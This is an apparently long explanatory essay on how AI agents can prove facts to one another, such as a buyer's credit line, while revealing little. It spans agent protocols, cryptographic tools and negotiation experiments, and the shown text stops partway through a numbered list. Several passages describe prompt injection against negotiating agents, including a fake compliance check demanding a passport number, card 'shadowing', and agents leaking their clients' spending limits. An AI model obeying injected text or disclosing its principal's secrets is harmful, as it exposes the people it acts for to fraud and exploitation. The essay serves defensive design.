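# Minimal disclosure when AI agents verify one another

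## What AI agents tell one another and how claims are checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database or a payment service. The person or organisation that runs the agent is its operator. Agents now buy from other operators' agents, hand them work and ask them for data. Before such a deal, one side often needs to check a fact about the other, which the other's operator may prefer to keep private. Minimal disclosure means confirming the fact while revealing as little else as possible.

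A furniture maker's purchasing agent might ask a timber supplier's sales agent for $900,000 of oak, delivered now and paid for in 60 days. The supplier ships on credit only if the buyer has a bank credit line of at least $1 million and has authorised its agent to place an order of this size. The buyer meets both conditions, as its credit line is $2.4 million and its agent may spend up to $950,000 on oak. The supplier needs neither number to make its decision, and knowing the $950,000 limit would give it a large advantage in quoting a price.

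### What crosses the wire today

Two open protocols cover most of such an exchange. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool or a data source. The timber supplier could offer a full sales agent through A2A or just an ordering tool through MCP. In A2A, the agent at the other end is opaque by design. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the caller does not get that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

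What the caller does get is an agent card, a structured text file at a fixed path on the operator's web domain. Anyone can fetch it. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* fixes the fields, which for the timber supplier might look like this:

| Field | Entry in the supplier's card |
|---|---|
| Name, description, version | "Hardwood Sales Agent", a sentence on what it sells, 1.2.0 |
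| Provider (optional) | The company's name and website |
| Supported interfaces | The addresses where the agent takes requests, in order of preference |
| Capabilities | Whether it streams partial results, which extensions it supports, whether logged-in callers can get a fuller card |
| Security schemes (optional) | How to log in: API key, HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect or mutual TLS |
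| Input and output modes | Plain text, JSON |
| Skills | "Quote a price" and "take an order", with descriptions, tags and sample requests |
| Signatures (optional) | Digital signatures over the rest of the card |

The card has no standard fields for the model that runs the agent, the agent's spending limits and past conduct, or its operator's finances. The specification requires a card only from the agent that receives requests. The purchasing agent sends the requests, so it does not need one, even though the buyer's ability to pay is what is in doubt.

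If the furniture maker publishes a card anyway, the card will contain the operator's own description of its agent. In *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) complained that nothing tied a card's fields to evidence, so a malicious party could forge, omit or alter them. Version 1.0 of A2A, frozen in March 2026, has since specified exactly how to sign cards, but signing remains optional. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare explains that a valid signature shows that the card has not changed since the holder of some key signed it, but the reader must still decide whether to do business with that key's owner. He also cites an attack known as shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which callers send their work.

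The purchasing agent then logs in using a scheme that the card lists as accepted. It obtains a credential outside the protocol and attaches it to every request. MCP works in much the same way. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorisation is optional, but web-based servers that use it should follow OAuth 2.1, a standard by which one service lets another act on a user's behalf. The caller sends an access token with each request. The token works for only one server and carries "scopes", which are named permissions such as reading files. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, finds that the latest revision adds no new authorisation concepts and only applies established web practice more clearly.

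The sales agent then asks whether the buyer can pay. The purchasing agent can attach the bank's credit letter and its own purchasing mandate, which reveals both the $2.4 million and the $950,000 figures, or it can just state that credit is sufficient and the order is authorised. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes current practice as this choice between raw data and an unverifiable self-report.

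He has three objections to the sentence. First, an attacker who gets hostile text into the purchasing agent's input can make it assert anything, an attack called prompt injection. Second, even without an attack, a language model's answers vary from run to run, and models are unreliable on precise numeric checks. Third, the furniture maker can disown the sentence later, because it names no exact statement or policy version. The supplier has therefore learned what the agent wrote, but little about the bank account.

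### Identity, permission and fact

The credit line is a claim, meaning a statement about the agent or its operator, and somebody has to verify it separately from authentication and authorisation. Authenticating the purchasing agent establishes who sent the request, in this case by showing that the token belongs to the furniture maker's account. Authorising it determines what that sender may do on the supplier's server, such as request quotes and place orders but not see other customers' prices.

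The word "authorised" is ambiguous here because it covers two permissions. The supplier permits the agent to use the ordering service, and the protocols handle that. The furniture maker permits its agent to commit $900,000 of company money, and the supplier has to verify this like any other fact. A valid login to the ordering service is weak evidence of the second permission, because an agent with a $5,000 limit could hold the same token.

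Engineers at the data company Eon report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking or enough provenance for a second person to check an answer, though they would still choose the protocol again. CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, quotes a security chief who likens MCP and A2A to dial tones, which connect a call but don't determine who has the right to make it.

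Checking a claim properly requires three roles. The issuer signs the claim, the prover presents it, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. For the credit line, the issuer is the bank, the prover is the purchasing agent and the verifier is the sales agent. A credit letter signed by the furniture maker itself would be worthless. The bank need not be online when the two agents meet, as long as the sales agent knows the bank's public key and has some reason to trust the bank. For the spending authority, the natural issuer is the furniture maker, because the supplier wants to establish that the company consents to what its agent is doing.

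### How far the protocols have spread, and what they leave out

MCP is now very widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of its developer kits above 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year, though this is not a count of users because automated builds download the same package repeatedly. Evidence of A2A's adoption is more mixed. The project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026), and Ghumare counts more than 150 supporting organisations. But organisations can support A2A without using it, and in November Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) found only five of 22 AI firms using it. Companies also struggle to move agents of any kind beyond the pilot stage. In a survey by the software vendor Collibra, cited by CBINEWS, 76% had hit major obstacles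 on the way to full production during the previous year. It is therefore technically ordinary for a purchasing agent to deal with a stranger's sales agent over A2A, but commercial use is still at a fairly early stage.

Neither protocol gives the purchasing agent a standard place to put a proof. Gopalakrishna writes that they authenticate principals (the parties to an exchange) but cannot attest to properties of data. The current specifications support this. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the A2A message format, allows four kinds of content in a message: text, raw bytes, a link, or structured data. Its five security schemes are all ways of logging in. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an MCP tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments in ordinary readable form, and clients should distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless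 it comes from a trusted server. Under the July 2026 revision, callers should identify themselves on every request, but they fill in that label themselves, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no proof mechanism among the additions.

Although the protocols have no slot for a proof, an A2A message can carry one because it can carry any structured data. An agent can also declare an extension on its card and mark it as required. Gopalakrishna built such an attachment and ran it over both protocols. But agents that are strangers to each other have no agreed format, so if the furniture maker's agent attached a valid proof, the sales agent would be unable to interpret it.

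### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a digest that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, or to recover an unpredictable input from its digest. A supplier that keeps the digest of a contract can therefore check later whether someone has changed the text, even by one character.

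To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key and publishes a matching public key so that others can check it. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the bank's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its private key is 7. Real keys run to hundreds of digits. To sign a letter whose digest is 4, the bank computes 4⁷ modulo 33, the remainder after dividing 4⁷ by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by computing 16³ modulo 33, which gives back 4. If the furniture maker changes the letter so that its digest becomes 5, the check fails. The supplier needs the whole letter to compute its digest, so a plain signature forces the furniture maker to show everything or nothing.

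A **salted commitment** fixes a value without revealing it. Suppose a bank certifies a credit line that a purchasing agent may later need to show a supplier. If the bank hashed only the credit line, the supplier could hash every multiple of $100,000 up to $10 million, a hundred guesses, and see which digest matched. The bank therefore draws a long random number, called the salt, and hashes it together with the value. The resulting commitment hides the value because nobody can guess the salt, and it binds the bank because nobody can find another salt and value that produce the same digest. To open the commitment, the purchasing agent shows the supplier both the salt and the value. Putting several salted fields under one signature makes a card whose fields an agent can reveal one at a time.

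Gopalakrishna uses a different kind, the Pedersen commitment, which allows arithmetic on hidden values. It has the form C = vG + rH, where v is the value, r is random, and G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Without learning v, the supplier can subtract 1,000,000 × G from a commitment to the credit line to get a commitment to the credit line minus $1 million. A range proof then shows that this hidden difference is not negative.

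**Merkle tree.** Suppose the bank's letter has four fields: company name, age of the account, credit line and missed payments. The bank makes a salted commitment to each, c₁ to c₄, and hashes each commitment into a leaf, L₁ to L₄. It hashes L₁ and L₂ together into N₁₂, L₃ and L₄ into N₃₄, and those two into a single root, which it signs. To show that c₃ belongs to the letter, the purchasing agent sends c₃, L₄ and N₁₂ along with the signed root. The sales agent then

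1. hashes c₃ to get L₃,
2. hashes L₃ with L₄ to get N₃₄,
3. hashes N₁₂ with N₃₄ and compares the result with the root.

This is an inclusion proof, which takes two extra digests for four leaves and only 20 for a million. The salts still matter because the supplier receives L₄ and, without them, could test whether it encodes zero, one or two missed payments.

Malkapuram and colleagues use a Merkle tree to record an agent's history. Each action becomes a leaf in an append-only log, and the log's operator periodically signs the root so that any later removal of an entry can be detected. Before hashing, they prefix leaves with one fixed byte and inner nodes with another, so that no one can pass off an inner node as a leaf.

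**Zero-knowledge proof.** So far the agent can prove that a commitment is in the bank's letter, but it would have to open the commitment to prove anything about the number inside. A zero-knowledge proof lets it prove a statement about the number without opening the commitment. The definition has three parts. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement, and soundness means that no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false one, each except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that anyone could simulate what the verifier sees without having the secret, so the exchange reveals only that the statement is true.

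Schnorr's protocol, the classic small example, lets an agent prove that it knows a secret number. If the purchasing agent's secret is x = 7, the public value is y = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.

1. The agent picks a random number, 3, and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The supplier picks a random challenge, 4.
3. The agent replies with z = 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, reduced modulo 11 to 9 (powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23).
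4. The supplier checks that 2⁹ equals 8 × 13⁴ modulo 23. Both sides come to 6.

An agent that knows x always passes. An agent that does not know x can prepare an answer to only one challenge, because correct answers to two challenges for the same a would let it calculate x. It therefore succeeds one time in 11, and almost never with numbers of realistic size. The supplier could have written the whole transcript alone by choosing 4 and 9 first and working backwards to 8, so it learns nothing about x from the transcript as long as the challenges are drawn at random. In practice the agent usually derives the challenge from a hash of the exchange, which lets it send the proof in one message.

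Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that a zero-knowledge proof exists for any statement that one could check quickly given the right evidence, such as "the number in this commitment is at least 1,000,000". Yes-or-no conditions like this are called predicates. Malkapuram and colleagues propose pairing such a proof with an inclusion proof, and also use a credit line as their example. They write that the agent proves the value "is $1M", which taken literally would reveal the figure. Proving that the value is at least $1M keeps the exact figure hidden. The inclusion proof and the bank's signature are both necessary, because without them the furniture maker could commit to a made-up number and truthfully prove that it is at least 1,000,000.

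**Enclave and attestation.** The last tool is an enclave, an isolated part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The furniture maker could load an enclave with a small program that logs in to the bank, reads the available credit and outputs only "at least $1 million: yes". The chip hashes the program and signs the hash together with the output, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. The sales agent checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program whose code the agent's operator has inspected. The agent never sees that the available credit is $2.4 million, but it depends on the chip's isolation holding and on someone having read the code carefully.

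## What an agent's attributes, history and metadata give away

Cryptography and enclaves take effort to deploy, so it matters which facts about an agent would do damage if the wrong party learned them. Attributes describe what the agent is and what it may do, histories record what it has done, and usage metadata shows when and how often other parties call the agent or check claims about it.

Operators also have three separate reasons to withhold such facts, and the word "privacy" tends to obscure the differences between them. Personal privacy protects an individual, such as a customer whose order the agent handles. Trade secrecy protects a business whose rivals or trading partners would profit from knowing the fact. Security protects the agent and the systems behind it from attack.

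| Fact | Who could exploit it | How | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | An attacker | Chooses inputs known to work on that model | Security |
| Tools and endpoints | An attacker | Learns which systems the agent reaches and where to send requests | Security |
| Spending limit, deadline | The other side in a negotiation | Prices up to the limit, or stalls until the deadline | Trade secrecy |
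| Action log | A competitor | Works out volumes and plans | Trade secrecy, and personal privacy if the log covers customers |
| Past counterparties | A competitor or a current supplier | Courts the same suppliers, or sees how dependent the buyer is | Trade secrecy |
| Timing and number of checks | Anyone who sees the requests | Infers that a deal is under way | Trade secrecy |

In Gopalakrishna's case study, a trading agent has to show a risk agent that a retail client's order is within that client's limit. The size of the order is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because it relates to an identified person, so the firm should pass on only what the check needs, even between two of its own agents. The GDPR does not cover the furniture maker's credit line, because the furniture maker is a company. It has to guard that figure itself, and trade-secret law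 generally helps only owners who have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Once a spending limit is known, only changing it removes the risk, whereas an attacker gains little from knowing about the timber supplier's vulnerable ordering tool after the supplier has repaired it.

### Attributes as a map for attackers

In *SD Agent*, a draft internet standard, Cisco engineers Nandakumar and Jennings (2026) object that A2A's agent cards expose every capability to anyone who looks, so an attacker can list them and search for a way in. This is slightly overstated, since an operator decides which skills to list and can reserve a fuller card for callers who log in. But the timber supplier's card does help an attacker. The "take an order" skill indicates that the agent can write to the order system, its sample request gives the format of an input that works, and the card's login schemes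 show which kind of credential to steal. *SD Agent* hides most of the card by default, but the agent's name, description and software version are always visible. If the operator publishes its release notes, the version alone can show whether it has installed a particular fix.

The card has no standard field for the model an agent runs on, but this information would help an attacker. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) negotiate refunds, bills and sales on behalf of a simulated person. In some episodes, the other side's message contained a prompt injection, such as a fake compliance check that demanded a passport number. Gemma-4-E2B followed the injected instruction in 5% of these episodes and Qwen3.5-9B in 57%. An attacker who knows which model each agent uses can skip those running Gemma-4-E2B and target those running Qwen3.5-9B.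 If the model is open-weight, the attacker can also test injections on a private copy until one works, without the operator seeing the failed attempts. Withholding the model's name removes these advantages only if the agent's behaviour does not reveal the model.

### Histories and patterns of use

An action log can reveal a lot even when it omits the content of every action. In the log that Malkapuram and colleagues propose, each entry has the agent's identifier, a time, a type of action such as "approve invoice", a hash of the context and a signature. Someone who reads a year of the furniture maker's entries learns how many invoices it approves each month. A jump in March suggests a new product line or a large new customer. If the log also names counterparties, a rival can approach the same sawmills, and a sawmill that sees it is the only oak supplier can raise its price. The context hash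 covers details such as the policy version, and it has no salt in the format they print, so a reader can guess the version if only a few exist.

Operators also keep histories that they may not recognize as such. Gopalakrishna finds copies of sensitive values at most stages of an agent pipeline. Middleware and model providers log the arguments of tool calls, shared memory stores keep values that later sessions with different permissions can read, and the audit log repeats everything and becomes a "shadow database". A security team that logs every exchange to catch intruders can therefore make the privacy problem worse.

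Metadata about use can reveal a plan before the plan appears in an agent's history. Suppose a trading firm's risk agent usually handles five limit checks an hour, then receives 300 in ten minutes. Even if each check hides the order's size, anyone watching the requests can tell that the firm is trading heavily and might buy ahead of it. A bank that answers credit queries about a furniture maker from three timber suppliers in one morning can guess that the furniture maker plans to buy timber.

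### The price of a leaked spending limit

Suppose the furniture maker's agent also buys leather. A hide costs the supplier $80, and the agent may pay up to $120. The supplier doesn't know the agent's limit, but it knows that four in five customers will pay at most $90 and the rest will pay up to $120. If it quotes $90, everyone buys and it earns $10 per customer. If it quotes $120, only one customer in five buys, and it earns an average of $8 per customer. So it quotes everyone $90.

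The sale creates a surplus of $40, the difference between the supplier's cost and the most the agent may pay. The agent then accidentally reveals its limit.

| What the supplier does | Price | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the limit | $90 | $10 | $30 |
| Knows it and splits the difference | $100 | $20 | $20 |
| Knows it and presses | $119 | $39 | $1 |

On an order of 1,000 hides, the leak shifts up to $29,000 from the furniture maker to the supplier, although the hides and their production cost are the same. Before the leak, the furniture maker was protected because the supplier could not tell it apart from customers who would have refused to buy at $91.

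The loss is smaller if the buyer has alternatives. A second supplier offering the same hides at $95 holds the price to about $95, whatever the first supplier knows. The loss also depends on timing. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) describe a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. The seller can use her deadline as leverage until they agree on a price. After that, she can reveal it safely, and doing so may help them arrange a quick handover. Yang and Nyarko also explain that negotiators disclose too little because both sides share the gains from openness, but only the one who discloses risks being exploited.

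### Experiments with leaked limits

A leak hurts the buyer only if the other side uses it. Liu measured the worst case by scripting the counterparty. When it detects the agent's limit in a message, it offers exactly that amount and does not move. In one episode, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the regulator about anything below $145, and the deal closed at $145.

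Liu scored each deal from 0, for one exactly at the agent's limit, to 1, for the best a careful agent could obtain. A rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but 0.00 after Liu added one sentence stating its limit. Two language models lost about 0.3 each, counting only cases where they reached a deal with and without the added sentence and had not already revealed their limit. The fall to zero follows from the script, so these figures measure what a ruthless opponent could take. Without such prompting, the 17 models disclosed their limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model, so these leaks are common, at least among open-weight models of modest size.

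With a language model on both sides, the result can reverse. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models haggled over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, buyer and seller simultaneously submitted a price and a message, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the asking price. Each model played both roles, with 80 trials for each arrangement of who knew what. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers took between 46% and 60% of the surplus, depending on the model. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, its share fell for all five models, to between 28% and 42%, the opposite of what game theory predicts. The informed sellers opened with lower prices and conceded more, as if knowing that a deal was possible made them settle for one. Buyers who knew only a range of possible costs opened low, often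 below the seller's real minimum, and kept the advantage.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar when they gave an agent selling a car a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. The buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 1 is its ideal deal, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. With 100 trials per condition, the seller's drop could be chance, but there was no sign that the list helped it. In their written reasoning, the agents described the other side's priorities accurately, but they then tended to accommodate those priorities without asking for anything in return.

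This is some reassurance to an operator whose agent discloses too much, but probably not for long. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found conditions in which a leak benefits the agent that receives it. In the shortest game, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or refuse. When the seller named the price, telling it what the good was worth to the buyer raised its gain for all ten models. When the buyer named the price, the same information left the seller no better off for nine of the ten, since it could only accept or refuse. The comparison is slightly confounded, because the baseline gave both sides a hint that a deal was possible and the leak condition withheld that hint from the buyer. When both sides knew the exact values, GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first took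 97.3% of the surplus, against 68.8% when they knew only that a deal was possible. In the leather example, 97.3% corresponds to a price of about $119. With six messages instead of two, their share fell to 74.5%.

Erdogan and colleagues also ran sealed-price auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Giving exact values and costs only to the sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains in all four models tested. Giving them to everyone often reduced the total gains, because sellers asked for more, most buyers offered less, and profitable trades fell through. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 64.1% of the possible gains instead of 94.6%. But when agents bartered ten kinds of goods, exact values helped nine of the ten models find better trades. With only two kinds of goods, several of the strongest models did better with just a ranking of what the other side preferred, so agents in simple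 deals can often disclose less than exact values and still trade well.

Training can make a seller bargain much harder. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller. Prices rose by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and with the harsher method the average buyer paid more than the good was worth to it. Prices rose whether or not the seller had the buyer's limit, so the increase is evidence of harder bargaining in general rather than better use of a leak. A trained seller may not even need a leak to find the buyer with the most to spend. In a transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained seller faced three buyers with hidden budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. The seller detected that two of them had stopped raising their offers, sent its remaining messages to the third and sold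 to that buyer, which had the highest budget.

The evidence on leaked limits is thin. All of it comes from artificial games, mostly with the same model on both sides, and none of these studies follows a deployed agent whose limit reached a real supplier. I take little reassurance from the experiments where informed agents bargained badly, because a supplier who learns the limit doesn't have to let a language model set the price. One line of ordinary code could quote a dollar below the limit, which is close to what Liu's script does.

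### Knowing which model is on the other side

An agent's model affects how well it bargains, so the model's name is useful commercially as well as to attackers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller. When the top models of two providers met, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's Gemini took 67% of the surplus as a buyer against other providers' models, while Alibaba's Qwen kept 27% as a seller. Between the weakest models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, while none did between the strongest.

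A supplier who knew that it faced a weak model could therefore keep proposing bad contracts until the agent signed one. But Liang and Xu varied the opponent, and they do not report naming the opponent's model in the prompts. The case for hiding the model's name in a negotiation is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested directly whether an agent gets a better price when it is told which model it faces.

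The operator's instructions may deserve more protection than the model's name. In Liang and Xu's experiment, how patient each agent's prompt told it to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design produced. Both sides knew these settings, so the experiment does not show how much keeping them secret would have helped. But it suggests that an agent should withhold instructions such as "we need the leather by Friday", along with its spending limit.

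### Harmless facts that reveal something together

Agents often reveal part of a secret. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark of negotiations among several agents, GPT-4 agents partially leaked 48.8% of their private facts and fully leaked 11.0%. Partial leaks matter because the other side can combine them. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) shows that a series of offers can also reveal a budget.

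The leather buyer could reveal its price limit without stating it. Suppose its card mentions that a human must approve any order above $120,000, which would reassure a supplier, and an old invoice shows that the company buys 1,000 hides at a time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives $120 a hide, the most that the agent can pay without asking anyone. Other facts also reveal more in combination. A software version becomes sensitive once someone publishes a flaw in it, and a burst of credit checks is more revealing to an observer who also knows that the checks came from timber suppliers.

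An observer can combine two facts only if it knows that they concern the same agent. This is why Nandakumar and Jennings treat linkability, the ability to tell that two presentations came from one agent, as a separate problem. For example, one supplier may have seen the furniture maker's approval threshold and another the invoice. If the furniture maker's agent shows both suppliers an identical card, they can match the cards and do the division.

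## What a minimal-disclosure protocol has to achieve

The timber supplier does not want to ship $900,000 of oak to a buyer that cannot pay. The furniture maker wants to buy the oak without revealing its $2.4 million credit line or its agent's $950,000 limit. Judging whether a protocol serves both of them requires conditions precise enough to tell whether a given scheme meets them. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines four for AI agents: completeness, soundness, minimal disclosure and zero knowledge.

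### The four definitions

They assume that whoever runs an agent's software can tamper with it. The agent therefore has a public identity document, which lists its model and tools and how to check each of them. Every run leaves a trace τ, the full record of the agent's outputs, its tool calls and their results. For the purchasing agent, the trace would include the bank's reply of $2.4 million and the mandate with the $950,000 limit. The supplier receives only an output m, such as "credit line at least $1 million: yes". An output is authentic if it occurs in a valid trace of the agent that the identity document describes. The prover computes a proof π from m and τ, and the supplier runs Verify(m, π), which returns 1 for accept or 0 for reject.

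Completeness is slightly stricter here than in the general definition, which allows a negligible chance of failure. If m comes from a valid trace, Verify(m, π) = 1 with probability 1, so a furniture maker whose agent queried the bank never loses the order because of the proof system.

Soundness again means that no efficient attacker can produce an inauthentic m together with a π that the supplier accepts, except with negligible probability. "Negligible" means that as the security parameter λ (in practice, the key length) grows, the probability falls faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other fixed power of 1/λ. If the bank replied $600,000, the furniture maker cannot change the figure to $2.4 million and have the supplier accept the resulting "yes". When a run has several parts, such as a model call and a bank query, Grigor and colleagues combine a proof for each. They show that the combination is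 sound against attackers that every part can withstand, so one weak part can be enough to break it.

Soundness in this sense concerns where a message came from, not whether it is true. If the purchasing agent's language model misreads $600,000 as $6 million, its "yes" is still an authentic output, and the supplier's check passes. A careful designer would use a short fixed program for the comparison and name that program in the identity document.

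Minimal disclosure is defined for one sensitive value σ at a time. A scheme meets the definition if the verifier cannot learn more about σ from π than it could already derive from the identity document and m. If σ is the $2.4 million credit line, the supplier may learn from m that the line is at least $1 million, but the proof must not help it narrow the figure further. Somebody has to list the secrets in advance, because a proof that hid the credit line but displayed the purchasing mandate would still meet the definition for the credit line, while giving the supplier the number it most wants when it quotes a price.

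Zero knowledge removes the need for a list. It requires an efficient program, the simulator, that receives m but not the trace and produces fake proofs that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. The supplier therefore learns from a real proof only that m is authentic, and nothing more about the trace, including the credit line, the mandate and the agent's instructions.

Taken literally, this last definition is too strong. A supplier that doubted m could run the simulator itself. The fake proof would pass verification if m were authentic. It would fail if m were not, because otherwise anyone could use the simulator to prove a false claim. The supplier could therefore check m without a proof from anyone else. Cryptographers avoid this problem by giving the simulator a power that a real prover lacks. In Schnorr's protocol, the simulator picks the challenge before it writes the first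 message. In one-message systems, it typically chooses the public parameters.

### A promise relative to what is already public

Both privacy definitions limit what the proof adds to public knowledge, but not what is already public. Suppose the supplier initially thinks the credit line could be any multiple of $100,000 up to $5 million, or 50 possible figures. The answer "at least $1 million" leaves 41. If the identity document names the bank's programme for lines between $2 million and $3 million as the agent's data source, only 11 remain. A scheme that satisfies both definitions does not narrow those 11 any further.

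If the agent's output had been "the credit line is $2.4 million", only one figure would remain possible, and a perfect zero-knowledge proof could accompany it without violating the definitions. An operator can therefore use the best available proof system and still reveal the secret through a badly chosen question or an identity document that discloses too much. The operator has to choose the question and the document separately, and the definitions don't help with that.

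Grigor and colleagues also assume that the verifier follows the protocol, though it may try to extract secrets such as login keys and prompts from what it receives. A supplier negotiating over $900,000 has reasons to deviate from it. The supplier could ask for a proof that the line is at least $2 million, then $3 million, then $2.5 million. Each proof would be valid, but together the answers would narrow down the size of the line.

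### Failures that a sound and private proof still allows

Suppose the purchasing agent obtains a proof on 1 June, the bank cuts the credit line to $500,000 on 10 June, and the agent sends the old proof on 15 June. The proof still verifies because the output was authentic when the agent produced it. Protection against this is called freshness. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme lacks it and that a dishonest operator can replay old proofs or present stale outputs.

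The usual remedy is a nonce, a single-use random number that the verifier sends and the prover must build into its answer. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes an operating system for agents in which a trusted core, the kernel, holds each agent's signing key. The kernel generates new nonces for each encounter and then issues a session token that expires when either agent stops running. A nonce shows that the proof is recent, but the data behind it may still be old. The purchasing agent could answer today's nonce with a proof about a letter the bank signed in March. The supplier also has to check the letter's date, or have the agent prove that the letter is less than, say, a week old.

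A fresh proof can also be used in the wrong deal. A dishonest leather dealer, for example, might negotiate with the furniture maker while ordering oak on credit from the timber supplier. The supplier sends the dealer a nonce, and the dealer passes it to the furniture maker's agent as its own. The agent returns a proof of good credit, which the dealer forwards to the supplier. Binding prevents this by making the proof cover the names of both parties and the order number along with the nonce, so the supplier can see that it belongs to another transaction.

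The supplier might also sell the proof to a rival of the furniture maker, or show it to a sawmill as evidence that a creditworthy customer is in the market. The interactive form of Schnorr's protocol prevents this, because the supplier could have written the whole transcript alone, so the transcript proves nothing to anyone else. The one-message form, where the agent derives the challenge from a hash, is more convenient, but the supplier could not have made that proof itself. The proof therefore convinces anyone who sees it, and the furniture maker loses control over who else learns the fact.

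Cryptographers call a proof non-transferable if the verifier cannot use it to convince anyone else. In the literature on credentials, the word means that the holder cannot lend the credential to someone else. The furniture maker would worry about the first kind of transfer and the supplier about the second, since a company with no money could rent a creditworthy company's letter.

Finally, the protocol has to let issuers revoke what they have signed, because otherwise the old signature keeps verifying after they change their minds. A bank may withdraw a credit letter before it expires, and a furniture maker may dismiss an agent that has been ordering too much leather. Agents make the problem bigger when they delegate, as when a purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to handle freight and gives it some of its own authority. In *AgentKernel*, the sub-agent's certificate cannot outlast its parent's,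 and revoking the parent's certificate immediately invalidates every certificate that descends from it.

### Unlinkability and the first anonymous credentials

A proof that reveals nothing about the credit line can still show which agent sent it. In VET, an agent's identifier is the hash of its identity document, so two suppliers who each receive a perfect zero-knowledge proof from the same agent can link the proofs by matching the identifiers, just as they could match identical agent cards.

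Chaum (1985), in *Security without Identification*, feared a "dossier society" in which organisations would match their records on a person through a shared identification number. He proposed that people use a different pseudonym with each organisation, generated at random by a small computer that they own. In his example, organisation B knows a customer as 451 and organisation C knows the same customer as 314. B certifies something about 451, the customer's computer transforms the certificate into one about 314, and C accepts it. Even if B and C pool their records and tap every communication line, they cannot match the two numbers. The scheme also protects organisations, which can each limit a person to one pseudonym and hold people responsible for abuse under any of their pseudonyms.

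In the efficient schemes of the 1990s, a user who wanted to show a credential ten times without linking the occasions needed several signatures from the issuer, because each signature is a unique number and showing it twice links the two occasions. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001) gave the first practical scheme in which one credential works any number of times. The user proves in zero knowledge that she has the signature, without showing it. Each showing took three rounds and about 22 exponentiations on each side, which was practical even on the computers of the time.

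They also defined security by simulation, but for a whole system instead of a single proof. They imagined an ideal world in which a trusted party carries every message and tells a verifier only that the user in this session has a credential from a certain organisation. The real system is secure if a simulated attacker in the ideal world could achieve everything that an attacker can achieve in the real one. This is a better model for agents than a definition for a single proof, because it includes what colluding verifiers can learn together.

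Camenisch and Lysyanskaya made sharing all-or-nothing to discourage lending, so a user who lends one credential also lends all her others. This might deter a furniture maker with a valuable set of credentials, but it would not deter a shell company set up to rent out a single one.

Unlinkability is limited when the furniture maker orders oak, because the supplier needs a delivery address. The furniture maker gains most from it earlier, when its agent asks a dozen suppliers for quotes and it would prefer that they not notice the requests come from a single large buyer.

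### Credentials that unlock other credentials

In practice both sides have something to hide, not just the buyer, and they are strangers, so one of them has to disclose something first. Research on automated trust negotiation began with this problem. Winslett and colleagues had suggested that servers as well as clients might present credentials, but left open how the two sides would build up trust. *Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, 2000) worked out a procedure, and one of its motivating cases was a software agent looking for new suppliers.

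Each side attaches an access policy to each of its credentials, stating what the other side must show before it may see that credential. The two sides then take turns. The oak purchase might go as follows:

1. The purchasing agent asks for 60 days' credit.
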